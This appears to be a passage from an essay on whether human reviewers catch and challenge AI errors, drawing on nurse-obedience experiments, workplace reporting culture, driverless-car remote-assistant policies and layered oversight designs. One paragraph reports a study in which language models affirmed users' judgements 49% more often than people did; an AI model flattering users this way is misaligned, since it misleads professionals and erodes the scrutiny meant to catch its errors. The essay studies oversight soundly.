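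No organization appears to publish how many of an AI's errors its own reviewers catch. SB 1246 will make California publish statistics about driverless cars, such as how quickly local technicians respond to incidents, but the bill's digest includes no measure of how often remote assistants give the right answer.

### Whether a reviewer will object

A test can show that someone recognises errors when nobody minds hearing about them, but at work that person may have to contradict a manager. In a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, a doctor the nurses didn't know telephoned them at their hospital and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on an unfamiliar drug's label. Of the 22 nurses, 21 were ready to do it before an observer stopped them.

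Rank and Jacobson (1977) tried something similar with a drug that the nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 were prepared to give the overdose. The experiments are small and old, and they can't separate the effect of knowing the drug from that of having someone to ask. But they suggest that an employer can get more objections from equally qualified people by changing the conditions they work under.

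Banks worries that professionals who get a confident answer from AI will consult their colleagues less, and cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. Reviewers who get used to agreement may also become worse at taking criticism. This is plausible, but the study measured how models respond to users and did not test whether reviewers miss more errors as a result. An organization could guard against the risk by having pairs of reviewers regularly discuss a few cases on which they disagreed.

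Managers also influence what reviewers admit. Amy Edmondson (1996) found that better-led nursing units recorded more medication errors, probably because nurses there felt safer reporting them. When an assistant at the driverless-vehicle company Waymo makes a mistake, Waymo immediately decertifies them until they have retrained. Aurora, another driverless-vehicle company, investigates why the error happened and bans retaliation against staff who report fatigue or safety concerns. Waymo's rule quickly removes unreliable assistants from live work, but it also gives staff a reason to hide doubtful answers that nobody has noticed.

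Reviewers also need someone who can act on their objections. Gaube and colleagues suggest spreading oversight across several people. An operator might check single outputs and pass borderline cases to an expert, while a compliance officer makes sure that front-line staff and developers talk to each other. Organizations can also test whether objections reach the right person. They could plant an error that a junior reviewer has no power to fix, then see how long the error takes to reach someone who can fix it and whether anyone along the way tells the reviewer to drop it.
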